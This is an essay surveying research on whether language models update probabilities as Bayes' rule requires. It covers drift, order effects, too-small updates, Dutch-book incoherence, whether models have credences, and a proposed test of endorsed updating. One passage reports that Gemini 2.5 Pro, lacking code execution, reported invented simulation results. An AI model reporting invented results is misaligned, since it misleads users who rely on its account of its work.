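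Drift can mislead someone who uses a model to fill in missing data. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to simulate the rest. The simulated results provide no new evidence about the drug, so on average they should not change the company's estimate of the drug's effect, but drift can shift that estimate.

Long continuations are a hard test because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1 percent chance of losing track at each step has a 63 percent chance of doing so within 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore rely mainly on short continuations and remove outliers. They conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, and add that a model without the martingale property follows no reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning.

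A language model's token probabilities define a single distribution over whole sequences, and its prediction after any context is, by construction, a conditional probability under that distribution. A model whose predictions drift therefore still obeys the laws of probability for tokens, but it doesn't treat the outcomes as exchangeable. In ordinary text this may be sensible, since a row of zeros and ones on a web page may follow a pattern or have been invented by someone who avoids long runs. Drift is compatible with the theorem about training on log loss, because that theorem concerns the distribution of the training text. But someone who knows that the tosses are exchangeable still gets predictions from the model that no Bayesian with her information would make.

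### What does sensitivity to order cost?

Models often change their predictions when someone reorders the examples in a prompt. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction of exchangeable data, but ask how much it matters for a system scored by log loss. If the data come from a Bayesian's own model, another predictor's expected log loss exceeds the Bayesian's by the sum of the divergences of its predictions from the Bayesian's.

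Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.6, and a language model gives 0.55 when the examples come in one order and 0.65 when they come in another. Its expected log loss is only about 0.005 higher than the Bayesian's, and averaging its two answers would remove this extra loss. In general, the extra loss from using a single order equals the extra loss of the averaged prediction plus a nonnegative penalty for not averaging.

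Chlon and colleagues measured these quantities in Qwen 2.5. To prevent infinite losses, they first mixed a 1 percent share of uniform guessing into the models' predictions. After 256 outcomes with two possible values, the version with 7 billion weights had an extra loss of 0.020 bits per prediction, and the version with 14 billion had 0.011. With that many outcomes, someone who predicts the observed frequency does about as well as a Bayesian, so short series are more informative. After four outcomes with four possible values, some values have usually not appeared yet, and the frequency rule assigns them zero probability. The smaller model's predictions, averaged over orders, were closer to the Bayesian's than to this rule's by 0.76 bits.

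The model matched the Bayesian prediction less closely on harder problems. When it had to continue a series of paired numbers with a noisy linear relationship, it diverged from that prediction by 0.39 bits after 25 examples and 0.13 bits after 100.

The order effect comes largely from how a transformer represents position. When the researchers reset the position labels for each example, without retraining the model, the variance between orders fell about 21-fold, though the log loss rose slightly. How much the order effect adds to log loss depends on the task. On a broad multiple-choice exam, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples reduced log loss by only 0.002. When the model answered questions from a set of text passages, averaging over orders of the passages reduced log loss by 0.10 per token with Qwen, but only 0.01 with Llama 3.1. These results support the models as predictors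 over many cases, but are less reassuring to a user who asks one question and would have got a different probability with the passages in another order.

### Updates in the right direction, but too small

Coin tosses test updating about numbers. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested updating about more ordinary propositions, such as who a speaker's favourite author is. They compared the probabilities a model assigns to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" before and after the speaker says they prefer reading social observers. They also measured the probability the model assigns to that preference after each author's name.

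Under Bayes' rule, evidence should multiply the odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. The log odds should therefore change by the log of the likelihood ratio. Heads on the woman's coin is twice as probable on A as on B, so seeing heads should raise the log odds of A against B by ln 2, or about 0.69.

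The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between these expected changes and the observed ones, so it does not measure whether the changes are large enough. A model that always moved half as far as it should would have a correlation of 1, though after heads its credence in A would be 0.59 instead of 2/3. The slope of the line relating observed to expected changes does measure their size, and it is 1 for a Bayesian.

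Imran and colleagues tested base models from five families on 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and preceding conversation. The table shows the smallest and largest models they list from each family.

| Family | Weights (billions) | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 to 1.6 | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 to 12 | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.34 to 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 to 10 | 0.59 to 0.69 | 0.30 to 0.35 |
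| Llama 3 | 1.2 to 8 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.38 to 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 to 15 | 0.67 to 0.74 | 0.39 to 0.48 |

Larger models were more coherent, but every model updated too little. With slopes like these, evidence that should double the odds would typically raise them by only 23 to 40 percent. The researchers do not know why, though the shortfall was related to how improbable the wording of the evidence was.

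A low slope could reflect habits of writing as well as weak inference, because the probability a model gives a sentence may not be its credence in what the sentence means. The likelihoods come from texts in which the author's name comes before the preference, and the updated probabilities come from texts in which it comes after. A distribution over documents need not give these texts matching probabilities. Bayes' rule relates them only if the model treats the two sentences as reporting the same facts in either order.

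Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, applied the same coefficient to games. In one game, a model repeatedly plays against an opponent who is one of two types. The types differ in how often they choose each action, so each action is evidence of the opponent's type. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights), Qwen3 (32 billion) and gpt-oss (20 billion). They asked the models for their probabilities and also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate the opponent's type from the network's internal activity.

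In early rounds, the probes' estimates updated more coherently than the stated probabilities, but both became less coherent as play continued. For the probes, the coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10 of this game, and by the third turn in poker and in a word game with a hidden impostor. In Llama, the slope began near 1 and then fell. A network that tracked the proportion of rounds in which the opponent chose each action, but not the number of rounds, would show a similar pattern. After ten rounds, one more action can change the proportion by at most a tenth, whereas each action moves a Bayesian's log odds as far as it did at the start. Because Sobotka and colleagues trained the probes to be accurate, the probes may also pick up information that the model does not use.

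There is some sign that language models do not act on the beliefs a probe can decode from them. In about 95 percent of the repeated games, the models would have earned more by choosing the best response to the decoded belief. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a related gap in *BayesBench*, which tested models with 3 to 70 billion weights. Larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity over several turns of conversation, but did not reliably use it to make better forecasts. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found that the probabilities Llama 3.1 stated in two-player poker were slightly closer to those implied by the cards alone than to those of a Bayesian who also considered the opponent's actions.

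### Reconsidering without new evidence

A model can also change its probabilities without new evidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeatedly asked Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and OLMo 3 (7 billion) the same multiple-choice question, with their earlier answers in view. Because there were only a few possible answers, the researchers could read the exact probability of each from the network. A model's own earlier answers give it no new evidence, so its probabilities should stay the same on average.

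In Llama, they drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that a record of its own answers gives the model a summary of how uncertain it is. The researchers could reduce the early drift by first asking the question several times separately and putting the resulting "seed answers" in the prompt.

Training with a self-consistency loss greatly reduced the drift in both models. The training program has the model continue its series of answers, averages its predictions at a later step over many continuations, and penalizes the earlier prediction by its cross-entropy with that average. A stop-gradient holds the later prediction constant, so training adjusts only the earlier one. This is log loss with the model's average later prediction in place of the truth. Low drift does not establish accuracy, since a model that always gave four options 25 percent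 each would have no drift. The table shows Llama's results on a set of commonsense questions.

| Method | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers after five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
| Self-consistency training and five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |

Using five seeds restored the accuracy lost through repeated answering but made calibration worse. Combining training with five seeds improved calibration here. On a set of science questions, however, the trained model with a single seed had a calibration error of 0.194, compared with 0.125 for a direct answer. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the martingale property as necessary for Bayesian inference, but not as a guarantee of calibration.

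He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for drift over a longer stretch of reasoning. Their questions concerned future events, contested opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model rated the belief expressed at the beginning and end of the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1. They then fitted a line predicting the change in belief from the first rating. If beliefs of 0.7 rise to 0.75 on average and beliefs of 0.3 fall to 0.25, the line's slope is 0.25, whereas a Bayesian's slope should be zero.

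Positive slopes were common across models, subjects and prompts, so the models tended to become more confident in their first opinion as they reasoned. Higher slopes were also associated with worse Brier scores on questions with known outcomes. The measure is imperfect because a judge's rating of how confident a text sounds is not a probability, and a model that opens cautiously and ends with its real view would also have a positive slope. Even so, the result gives reason not to assume that more reasoning always brings a model closer to Bayesian updating.

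### What reasoning and code change

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) make the most thorough comparison of models with and without reasoning. They first tested whether a model's probabilities were coherent at a single time, using questions about future events, such as whether a coming film would score at least 95 percent on a review site. They checked whether two wordings of a question got the same probability, whether the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive answers added up to 1, and whether a broader event was given at least as high a probability as a narrower one it includes. A model that fails any of these checks is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets on which it is sure to lose money.

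When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked related questions in one conversation, the share fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion weights also improved markedly. These rates don't measure how large the inconsistencies were. Within a conversation, a model can read its earlier answers and make the next one fit. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting set of opinions shared across conversations. Someone who spreads the evidence over several conversations therefore cannot assume that the model starts each one with the same prior.

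The researchers tested updating separately, using two games. In one, Twenty Questions, the model guesses an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Nobody knows the correct likelihoods, so the researchers asked the model how probable each answer would be for each animal. To test whether the model's probabilities were consistent with one another, they combined these numbers by Bayes' rule and compared the result with the probabilities the model gave when it considered all the answers together.

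The other game, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer. The researchers invented five worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six experiments. The classes and experiments have fictional names so that a model cannot rely on anything it has read. The prompt gives the prior and the exact probabilities that govern every measurement. In each of up to six rounds, the model chooses an experiment, sees the result, and states its probability for each class.

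Without reasoning, all five models tested did badly at both games. Their probabilities diverged widely from the Bayesian ones after a few experiments, and they gathered less useful evidence. By the end, the probability they gave the true answer was more than 30 percentage points lower than that given by a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments.

The better models typically gave evidence too little weight, as in an example with four proteins that had equal prior probabilities. A measurement of −1.47 effectively ruled out two of them. The measurement was about 29 times as probable for a protein called Xylocorein as for one called Nebulase, so their probabilities should have been 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma 4 without reasoning gave 0.643 and 0.357. It favored the right protein, but updated as though the measurement were less than twice as probable for Xylocorein as for Nebulase.

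With reasoning switched on, the model gave 0.967 and 0.033. It wrote out the formula for the bell curve, calculated the likelihood for each protein and applied Bayes' rule. In the simpler version of ProteinWorld, the three models that could reason came close to the exact answer regardless of how many experiments they were given, and Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights did as well as the Bayesian agent throughout. The three models' remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes or truncated answers, and they often kept checking a correct result for thousands of tokens. In Twenty Questions, reasoning also helped every model, and Gemma 4 stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

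A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the likelihoods, so one has to estimate them by simulation. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities for four proteins after two experiments.

| Protein | Bayesian estimate | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
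| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |

With reasoning alone, the model's response correctly stated that a simulation was needed, but the model could not run one and reported invented results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it relied on the typical properties of each protein and assigned zero probability to two proteins whose combined probability should have been 42 percent. That mistake is especially serious if more evidence is coming, because conditionalizing can never raise a probability of zero. When it could run code, the model wrote a program that drew a million samples for each protein, and its answers matched the Bayesian estimate to within about 1.5 percentage points. It also matched the Bayesian agent's performance over whole games.

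In these tests, reasoning and code helped models calculate posteriors more accurately when the prompt supplied the prior and likelihoods. Outside such tests, a model usually has to estimate the prior and likelihoods itself, and writing out Bayes' rule correctly does not make those estimates accurate.

### Why do the results differ?

The studies take different things as the model's credence and compare it with different standards.

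| Study | What stands for the credence | Standard | Largest or newest models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falck and colleagues | Generated outcomes | No drift; a reference Bayesian | GPT-4 |
| Chlon and colleagues | Token probabilities | A reference Bayesian | Qwen 2.5 (14 billion weights) |
| Imran and colleagues | Probabilities of phrases | The model's own likelihoods | Qwen 2.5 (15 billion) |
| Kim and colleagues | Probabilities of answer options | No drift | Llama 3.1 (8 billion), OLMo 3 (7 billion) |
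| Sobotka and colleagues | Probe estimates and stated numbers | Likelihoods fixed by the game | Llama 3.1 (70 billion) |
| He and colleagues | Another model's ratings of the text | No predictable change | GPT-4o, Llama 4 |
| Filbry and colleagues | Stated numbers and token probabilities | The model's own likelihoods, or a known answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 (31 billion) |

Some of the conflict disappears once we separate whether models depart from exact Bayesian prediction from how much a departure reduces predictive accuracy. Falck and colleagues and Chlon and colleagues both find a departure. The first question has a yes-or-no answer, and a large enough experiment will detect even a tiny departure, but the reduction in accuracy is a matter of degree.

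Time to calculate also matters. A model that must state a posterior immediately has to do all the arithmetic inside the network, while one that reasons first can write down the intermediate steps. This probably explains why the same model can fail at ProteinWorld without reasoning and solve it with reasoning. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models judging a case as evidence came in deviated from Bayesian updating even when the prompt told them to follow it.

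Agreement with Bayes' rule can also be weak evidence that a model updates correctly. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the posteriors that GPT-4o and Claude stated with those implied by their own priors and likelihoods, and described both models as accurate despite statistically significant deviations. But in one of its experiments, 99 percent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96 percent of Claude's were infinite. When the likelihood ratio is infinite, Bayes' rule requires certainty whatever the prior, so any posterior near 1 will look right. Evidence of moderate strength is a better test because the correct posterior then depends on the prior.

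All the figures above come from models older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, and many come from models answering without reasoning. Newer models are likely to do at least as well on fully specified problems, where Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro already came close to the exact answer. It is harder to guess whether their opinions are more stable across conversations, or drift less when they reason about open questions.

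### When exact updating gives worse answers

A model can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still be less accurate than one that does not. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of having a model take account of evidence and measured how far each deviated from the Bayesian update (its "information processing gap"). Some methods were nearly Bayesian. Others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, and these often did better at the task.

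Suppose a patient has two symptoms that almost always occur together, and each is three times as probable with one disease as with another. A model that starts at even odds and treats the symptoms as independent multiplies the two ratios and gets 9 to 1, or 90 percent. The right answer is close to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. If the model updated only to 80 percent, it would violate Bayes' rule given its stated likelihoods, but it would be closer to the right answer.

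Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. This is consistent with Greaves and Wallace's theorem, under which conditionalizing is best according to the agent's own credences, though not necessarily according to the facts. But if a rule of thumb regularly beats the Bayesian calculation from the model's stated likelihoods, the model must be drawing on information those likelihoods leave out. The stated likelihoods may then poorly reflect what the network has learned, and an update that looks incoherent beside them might fit a different set of likelihoods well.

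### Teaching a model to update

Developers can also train models directly to update better. One reason to do so came from a simple task in which a model recommends flights by inferring the user's preferences from earlier choices. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?* reports that Gemma 2 models did much worse on this task than an optimal Bayesian, and their performance stayed the same as they received more information.

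Linlu Qiu and colleagues responded with Bayesian teaching, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that the method uses supervised fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. The model learns to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian who sees the same evidence.

In the coin case, a teacher of this kind would show the model that the probability of heads after one head is 2/3. The model could also learn this from recorded tosses, since log loss is lowest at 2/3, but it would need many tosses because each one is only heads or tails. The teacher's answers are less noisy, and they also show the model how to respond reasonably while still uncertain, whereas a teacher who already knew the user's tastes would show only the right choice.

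Bayesian teaching trains the model to match an external target, so the model cannot succeed by being consistently uninformative, as it can with the self-consistency loss. But the target depends on the prior and likelihoods that the researchers gave the teacher, just as the prior in ordinary training depends on the developers' choice of data.

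## Would a trained model endorse its own updating?

Bayesian teaching can bring a model's predictions close to those of an ideal Bayesian. Reflectively endorsed updating also requires that the model's update plan have the highest expected accuracy of any available plan, judged by the model's own credences, and that the model follow that plan. A trained model could meet this standard only if it has credences.

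### Does a model have credences?

Researchers often describe a language model as 75 percent confident of an answer, for example. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers generally mean such descriptions literally. They also argue that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Even if models do have credences, they argue, the usual methods of measurement may not detect them, in which case most of the descriptions are false.

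One could avoid the question of whether a model has any confidence of its own by using "confidence" to mean whatever number the model produces when asked. *BASIL* (2025), a study of whether models give in too readily to their users, does this explicitly and makes no claim about internal states. Keeling and Street argue that many researchers want more than such a number. These researchers want models to report their confidence honestly, and they worry that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has some confidence of its own to report.

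On this literal reading, credences are mental states that help to cause behaviour. The best argument that models have them would be that credences best explain the models' abilities. A model that finds its way around a simulated building by typing commands may have degrees of confidence about where things are, but it may instead rely on statistical patterns in language. Probes of a network's internal activity can classify the sentences it processes as true or false better than chance, so the network carries some information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that this information need not take the form of belief. Probes would get the same result from a system whose desires happened to correlate with the truth.

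Keeling and Street doubt three ways of measuring a model's credences, including asking for its confidence and asking it the same question many times. When a model states its confidence, the program picks the number partly at random. Asking many times gives a spread of answers, but the spread depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. A model that answers "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent at a temperature of 1 will answer "yes" 84 percent of the time at 0.5 and 60 percent at 2. Keeling and Street think the temperature used in training, usually 1, is a reasonable choice, but they still see no explanation of why the spread of answers should reveal a credence.

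The third method reads the credence from the token probabilities. Suppose someone asks whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, other affirmative answers 0.1, negative answers 0.2, "probably" 0.15 and irrelevant words 0.05. Its credence could then be any of these:

| Formula | Credence |
|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.50 |
| Probability of all affirmative answers | 0.60 |
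| Affirmative answers as a share of affirmative and negative ones | 0.75 |

Keeling and Street reject even the last formula because it leaves out "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the question. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend nearly the same formula and deliberately leave out phrases such as "I am quite sure". They argue that a model's choice of words ought to match its credence, and that nobody could check the match if the words helped to define the credence. This is a fair answer to the objection about "probably", but it doesn't address Keeling and Street's other objection, that rewording the question changes the probabilities.

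Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. From some of a model's answers about each case, they inferred a single number, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

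This is the kind of explanatory success that Keeling and Street found missing. It makes the hypothesis that strong models have credences more plausible than it was in 2024, though Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the number is a belief.

### Do norms of coherence apply to it?

Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of rationality may or may not apply to a language model, depending on its training. These norms apply to people, which is why a person who believes a contradiction is irrational, but they don't apply to objects like toasters.

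Their argument starts from the idea that belief aims at truth. A woman who isn't a chef makes no mistake by imagining that she is one, but she does if she believes it. Pre-training shapes a network's internal states to predict text. Those states can succeed without being true, because a false picture of the world would serve better if it predicted the text better. On this view, a model that has had only next-token training has no beliefs, even if its states represent the world. The view also implies that no norm requires the model to be consistent, since the text it learned from is full of contradictions.

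Further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, the states that produce those answers can acquire truth as part of their function. Connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text chosen for being true, might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues then apply James Joyce's version of the dominance argument, which measures accuracy by the Brier score. By that argument, a model that aims at truth should obey the probability axioms, just as a person should.

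The step from truth to the Brier score needs more support. Rewarding correct answers is one way to reward truth, but this has the same flaw as absolute error, which does not support the axioms. To apply Joyce's argument, we need a reason to think that training gave the model a strictly proper standard. A rater's approval of true answers does not provide that reason, though a Brier score in the reward would.

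Hofweber and colleagues also think it is hard to test whether a model meets the norms. A model that contradicts itself may have incoherent beliefs, or it may be accurately reproducing contradictory text. They suggest training models from scratch on artificial text whose coherence researchers can control.

They do not extend the argument to updating. They find it unclear what would count as evidence for a system that doesn't perceive the world, and Bayesian norms are about how to respond to evidence. Retraining or editing a model changes its beliefs from outside, not through the model's own response to reasons.

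This is convincing for changes to the weights, but less convincing for updating in context. Prompts already meet the expected-loss theorem's conditions on evidence, and a model that runs a program and reads the output seems to have evidence in much the same sense as a person reading an instrument.

Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think* that ChatGPT does not think, because thinkers are rational by nature and ChatGPT does not respond correctly to its evidence. How well a model does this varies, and strong models now respond almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires when a problem is fully specified. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reject the argument in *How LLMs Might Think* and suggest that if models think at all, they probably do so by association, without being subject to norms of rationality.

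### Can a next-word predictor be coherent?

Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that the design of language models prevents them from being coherent. When someone asks a model how likely an event is, the model predicts which number will come next in the text, which is a different task from estimating the event's probability.

In Goldstein's example, A and B cannot both be true, and the model's token probabilities reflect three views about how likely they are:

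| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| **Most probable number** | | **30%** | **40%** | **30%** |
| **Weighted average** | | **21%** | **25%** | **46%** |

Each view is coherent. But if the model always outputs the most probable number, and each question comes in a separate conversation, it will give 30 percent for A, 40 percent for B and 30 percent for "A or B". Someone betting at these probabilities would pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true and $40 for a ticket worth $100 if B is true, sell a $100 ticket on "A or B" for $30, and lose $40 whatever happens. A person unsure which view was right would instead average the three views and give coherent answers.

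The argument assumes that the model stays uncertain about which number to write. Goldstein defends this by noting that training on varied text discourages certainty about the next word. That is true of pre-training, but later training can reward the model for settling on one number. Suppose the views are right as often as their weights suggest, and the reward includes a Brier score for the number stated. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, training would push the model towards saying 21 percent for A every time, and 25 and 46 percent for the other questions. These numbers add up correctly. Training of this kind has not produced full coherence on unfamiliar questions, but the design of a next-word predictor does not rule it out.

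*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured how incoherent recent models are when every question comes in a separate conversation. Seven models read short records, such as a news source's past reports, and estimated how likely a new claim was to be true. They also estimated how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was to be true if the source was careful and if it was careless. The first estimate should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the model's probabilities that the source was careful or careless. GPT-6.1 Sol missed by 1.5 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. A bookmaker could turn a gap of 1.5 points into a sure profit of $1.50 on a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true.

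Other models did worse. Potash asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, while Gemini's tended to persist across wordings. The prompts supplied all the relevant facts, so these figures don't cover opinions that models bring from their training.

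Goldstein's claim that models can never be ideally rational may still be strictly true, since even GPT-6.1 Sol had a small persistent gap. But endorsement also matters for people, who are not exactly coherent either. On questions like these, the strongest models are incoherent by a few percentage points.

Goldstein also concedes that a model can be coherent within one conversation, where it has access to its earlier answers. On this view, each conversation creates a separate agent, which disappears when the conversation ends.

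### Which credences count?

A model may give one probability when asked, show another in its token probabilities and act on a third. To look for such differences in medical cases, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models in separate conversations how likely a patient was to have a condition and what to do about it. Knowing a model's decision as well as its stated probability made the diagnosis easier to predict, so the decisions drew on information that the stated probabilities left out. The difference was small for the strongest models.

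Smolin and Wilder reached a similar result with a different method. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90 percent as well as all the available answers combined. The strongest models also came close to following instructions about when to act, such as "act if the probability is above 20 percent", whether the instruction was given as a threshold, a bet or a pair of costs. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet.

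They also tested whether a model's beliefs stay the same across conversations. Two models reasoned about each case several times, and the researchers sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in these probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Some of what looks like a model's opinion therefore depends on the reasoning it produced in a particular conversation.

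This matters for endorsement because the expected-loss theorem rates plans by the same credences that the updating starts from. Suppose a model starts two conversations with different credences that the coin is A, as the woman and her friend did. In each conversation, the model may endorse the plan it has there, but it endorses no single plan in both.

If we take the distribution over sequences defined by the network's token probabilities as the prior, endorsement is too easy, because the theorem then implies that the network's own predictions are the best available. The table compares the expected total log loss of the earlier model, which overreacts to the first of two tosses, with that of the Bayesian predictions.

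| Predictions | By the model's own probabilities | By the true frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | 1.278 | 1.348 |
| Bayesian | 1.293 | 1.332 |

An untrained network with random weights would rate its own predictions best in the same way. So if token probabilities count as credences about text, every network with fixed weights endorses its own predictions of text. This guarantee doesn't extend to opinions about the coin. A model's answers to "Is this coin A?" before and after the toss are responses to different prompts, and the laws of probability for tokens do not require the answer before the toss to be an average of the possible answers after it.

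### Whose standard is the loss?

On one view, asking whether a model endorses its updating confuses the model with the process that trained it. The optimizer lowers the loss, while the network only turns contexts into probabilities. A low loss then shows that training selected accurate responses, but not what the network itself endorses. The forum post *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* takes a blunt version of this view, claiming that a model that seems to update on new data is only imitating the rationality in its training text.

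This view is right that a low loss does not show endorsement. Endorsement depends on the model's own credences, which can rank predictions differently from the training data, as the table shows. But the view does not rule out endorsement, because the theorem applies regardless of where a plan came from. If a woman's parents drilled her to conditionalize, that plan may still be best by her own credences, even though she never chose it. Training could likewise leave a model with coherent credences about coins and a settled disposition to conditionalize. The model would then meet the definition, and it might have come to do so by imitating rational writers.

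The opposing view is that a model meets a functional version of the standard if it can work out which plan its credences favour, notice when an update departs from that plan, and correct the update. Models that reason before answering can already work out which plan their credences favour. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that extra reasoning also brings their choices closer to the axioms of expected utility, though it warns that coherence is not enough for good behaviour.

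However, a model may know a rule without following it. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, models kept deviating from Bayes' rule even when the prompt told them to follow it. But large models that received a precise formula for a different update rule changed their verdicts roughly as the formula predicted. A prompt can evidently get a model to follow an update rule, so a model that follows Bayes' rule because it was prompted to does not necessarily rate that rule above the alternatives.

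*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* reports a more direct conflict between how models reason and which reasoning they approve of. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet first used base rates to judge whether a man or a woman was the pilot of a plane. They then rated a person who said that, of a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, the man was more likely to be a doctor. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-4o's median rating was 2 and Claude's was 1 for fairness, accuracy and intelligence alike.

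The charge of hypocrisy is doubtful. In another experiment, the same models almost always said that no nurses perform surgery. If that is right, a man and a woman who have both performed surgery are certainly both doctors, so the person the models condemned was wrong by the models' own estimates. The example also involves a gender stereotype, so the ratings may reflect social norms more than any opinion about updating.

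The functional view also has to meet the theorem's first condition. When a model correctly derives that conditionalizing has the lowest expected Brier score, it shows what an agent with a particular prior should do. The derivation amounts to endorsement only if the prior is the model's own and the model then uses the credences it derives. A model that calculates 2/3 on request but bets as though the probability were 0.55 has not endorsed an update of its own credences.

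### A test of endorsement

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by having a model choose an update plan in some conversations and checking how it updates in others. The experimenters would first ask for its credences in the four possibilities of the coin case, each in a separate conversation, because the theorem does not apply if these are incoherent. They would then state a scoring rule, describe several plans under neutral labels, and ask which one the model would adopt before the toss. Offering the plans in pairs would reveal circular choices, which Goldstein predicts for models that are unsure what they prefer. In new conversations, the experimenters would state the same coin, scoring rule and result, without mentioning the plans, and ask for a credence.

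The scoring rule and the source of the evidence should vary, so that reciting Bayes' rule is not always the right answer:

| Situation | Best plan | Credence in A after learning "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, the model sees the toss | Conditionalize | 2/3 |
| Absolute error, the model sees the toss | Become certain of the likelier coin | 1 |
| Brier score, a friend reports heads only for coin A | Metaconditionalize | 1 |

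A model that repeats textbook advice would tend to choose conditionalization in all three situations. A model that can evaluate plans, but whose updating is a separate habit from training, would choose the best plan in each situation and then report a credence near 2/3 every time, or lower if it underreacts. A model that meets the functional standard would choose the best plan in each situation and report the credence that matches it.

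Agreement could mean that the model kept to its earlier choice, or that it reasoned in the fresh conversation and repeated the calculation. The experimenters could therefore run a second version in which the model can still see its choice. If it follows its plan only then, the plan exists only in the conversation, as Goldstein's picture suggests. Zero–one loss would help distinguish the two explanations, because under it conditionalizing scores the same as jumping to 0.9 or 0.1. A model that chose one of these plans and kept to it would be doing so even though the score gave it no reason to prefer that plan.

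A limited search of papers from 2025 onwards found no study in which a model chooses an update rule and researchers then check whether it follows that rule. Existing studies use parts of this method. In the study of persuasion games, researchers checked models against rules they had assigned, and Yamin and colleagues compared beliefs and decisions across separate conversations. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the general principles that models state with their choices in concrete cases, though it concerns preferences, not updating.

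The coin case is favourable because the prompt supplies the prior and the likelihoods. To run the test on an open question, such as whether a bank will fail, researchers would first have to find a model whose credences about it stay the same from one conversation to the next.
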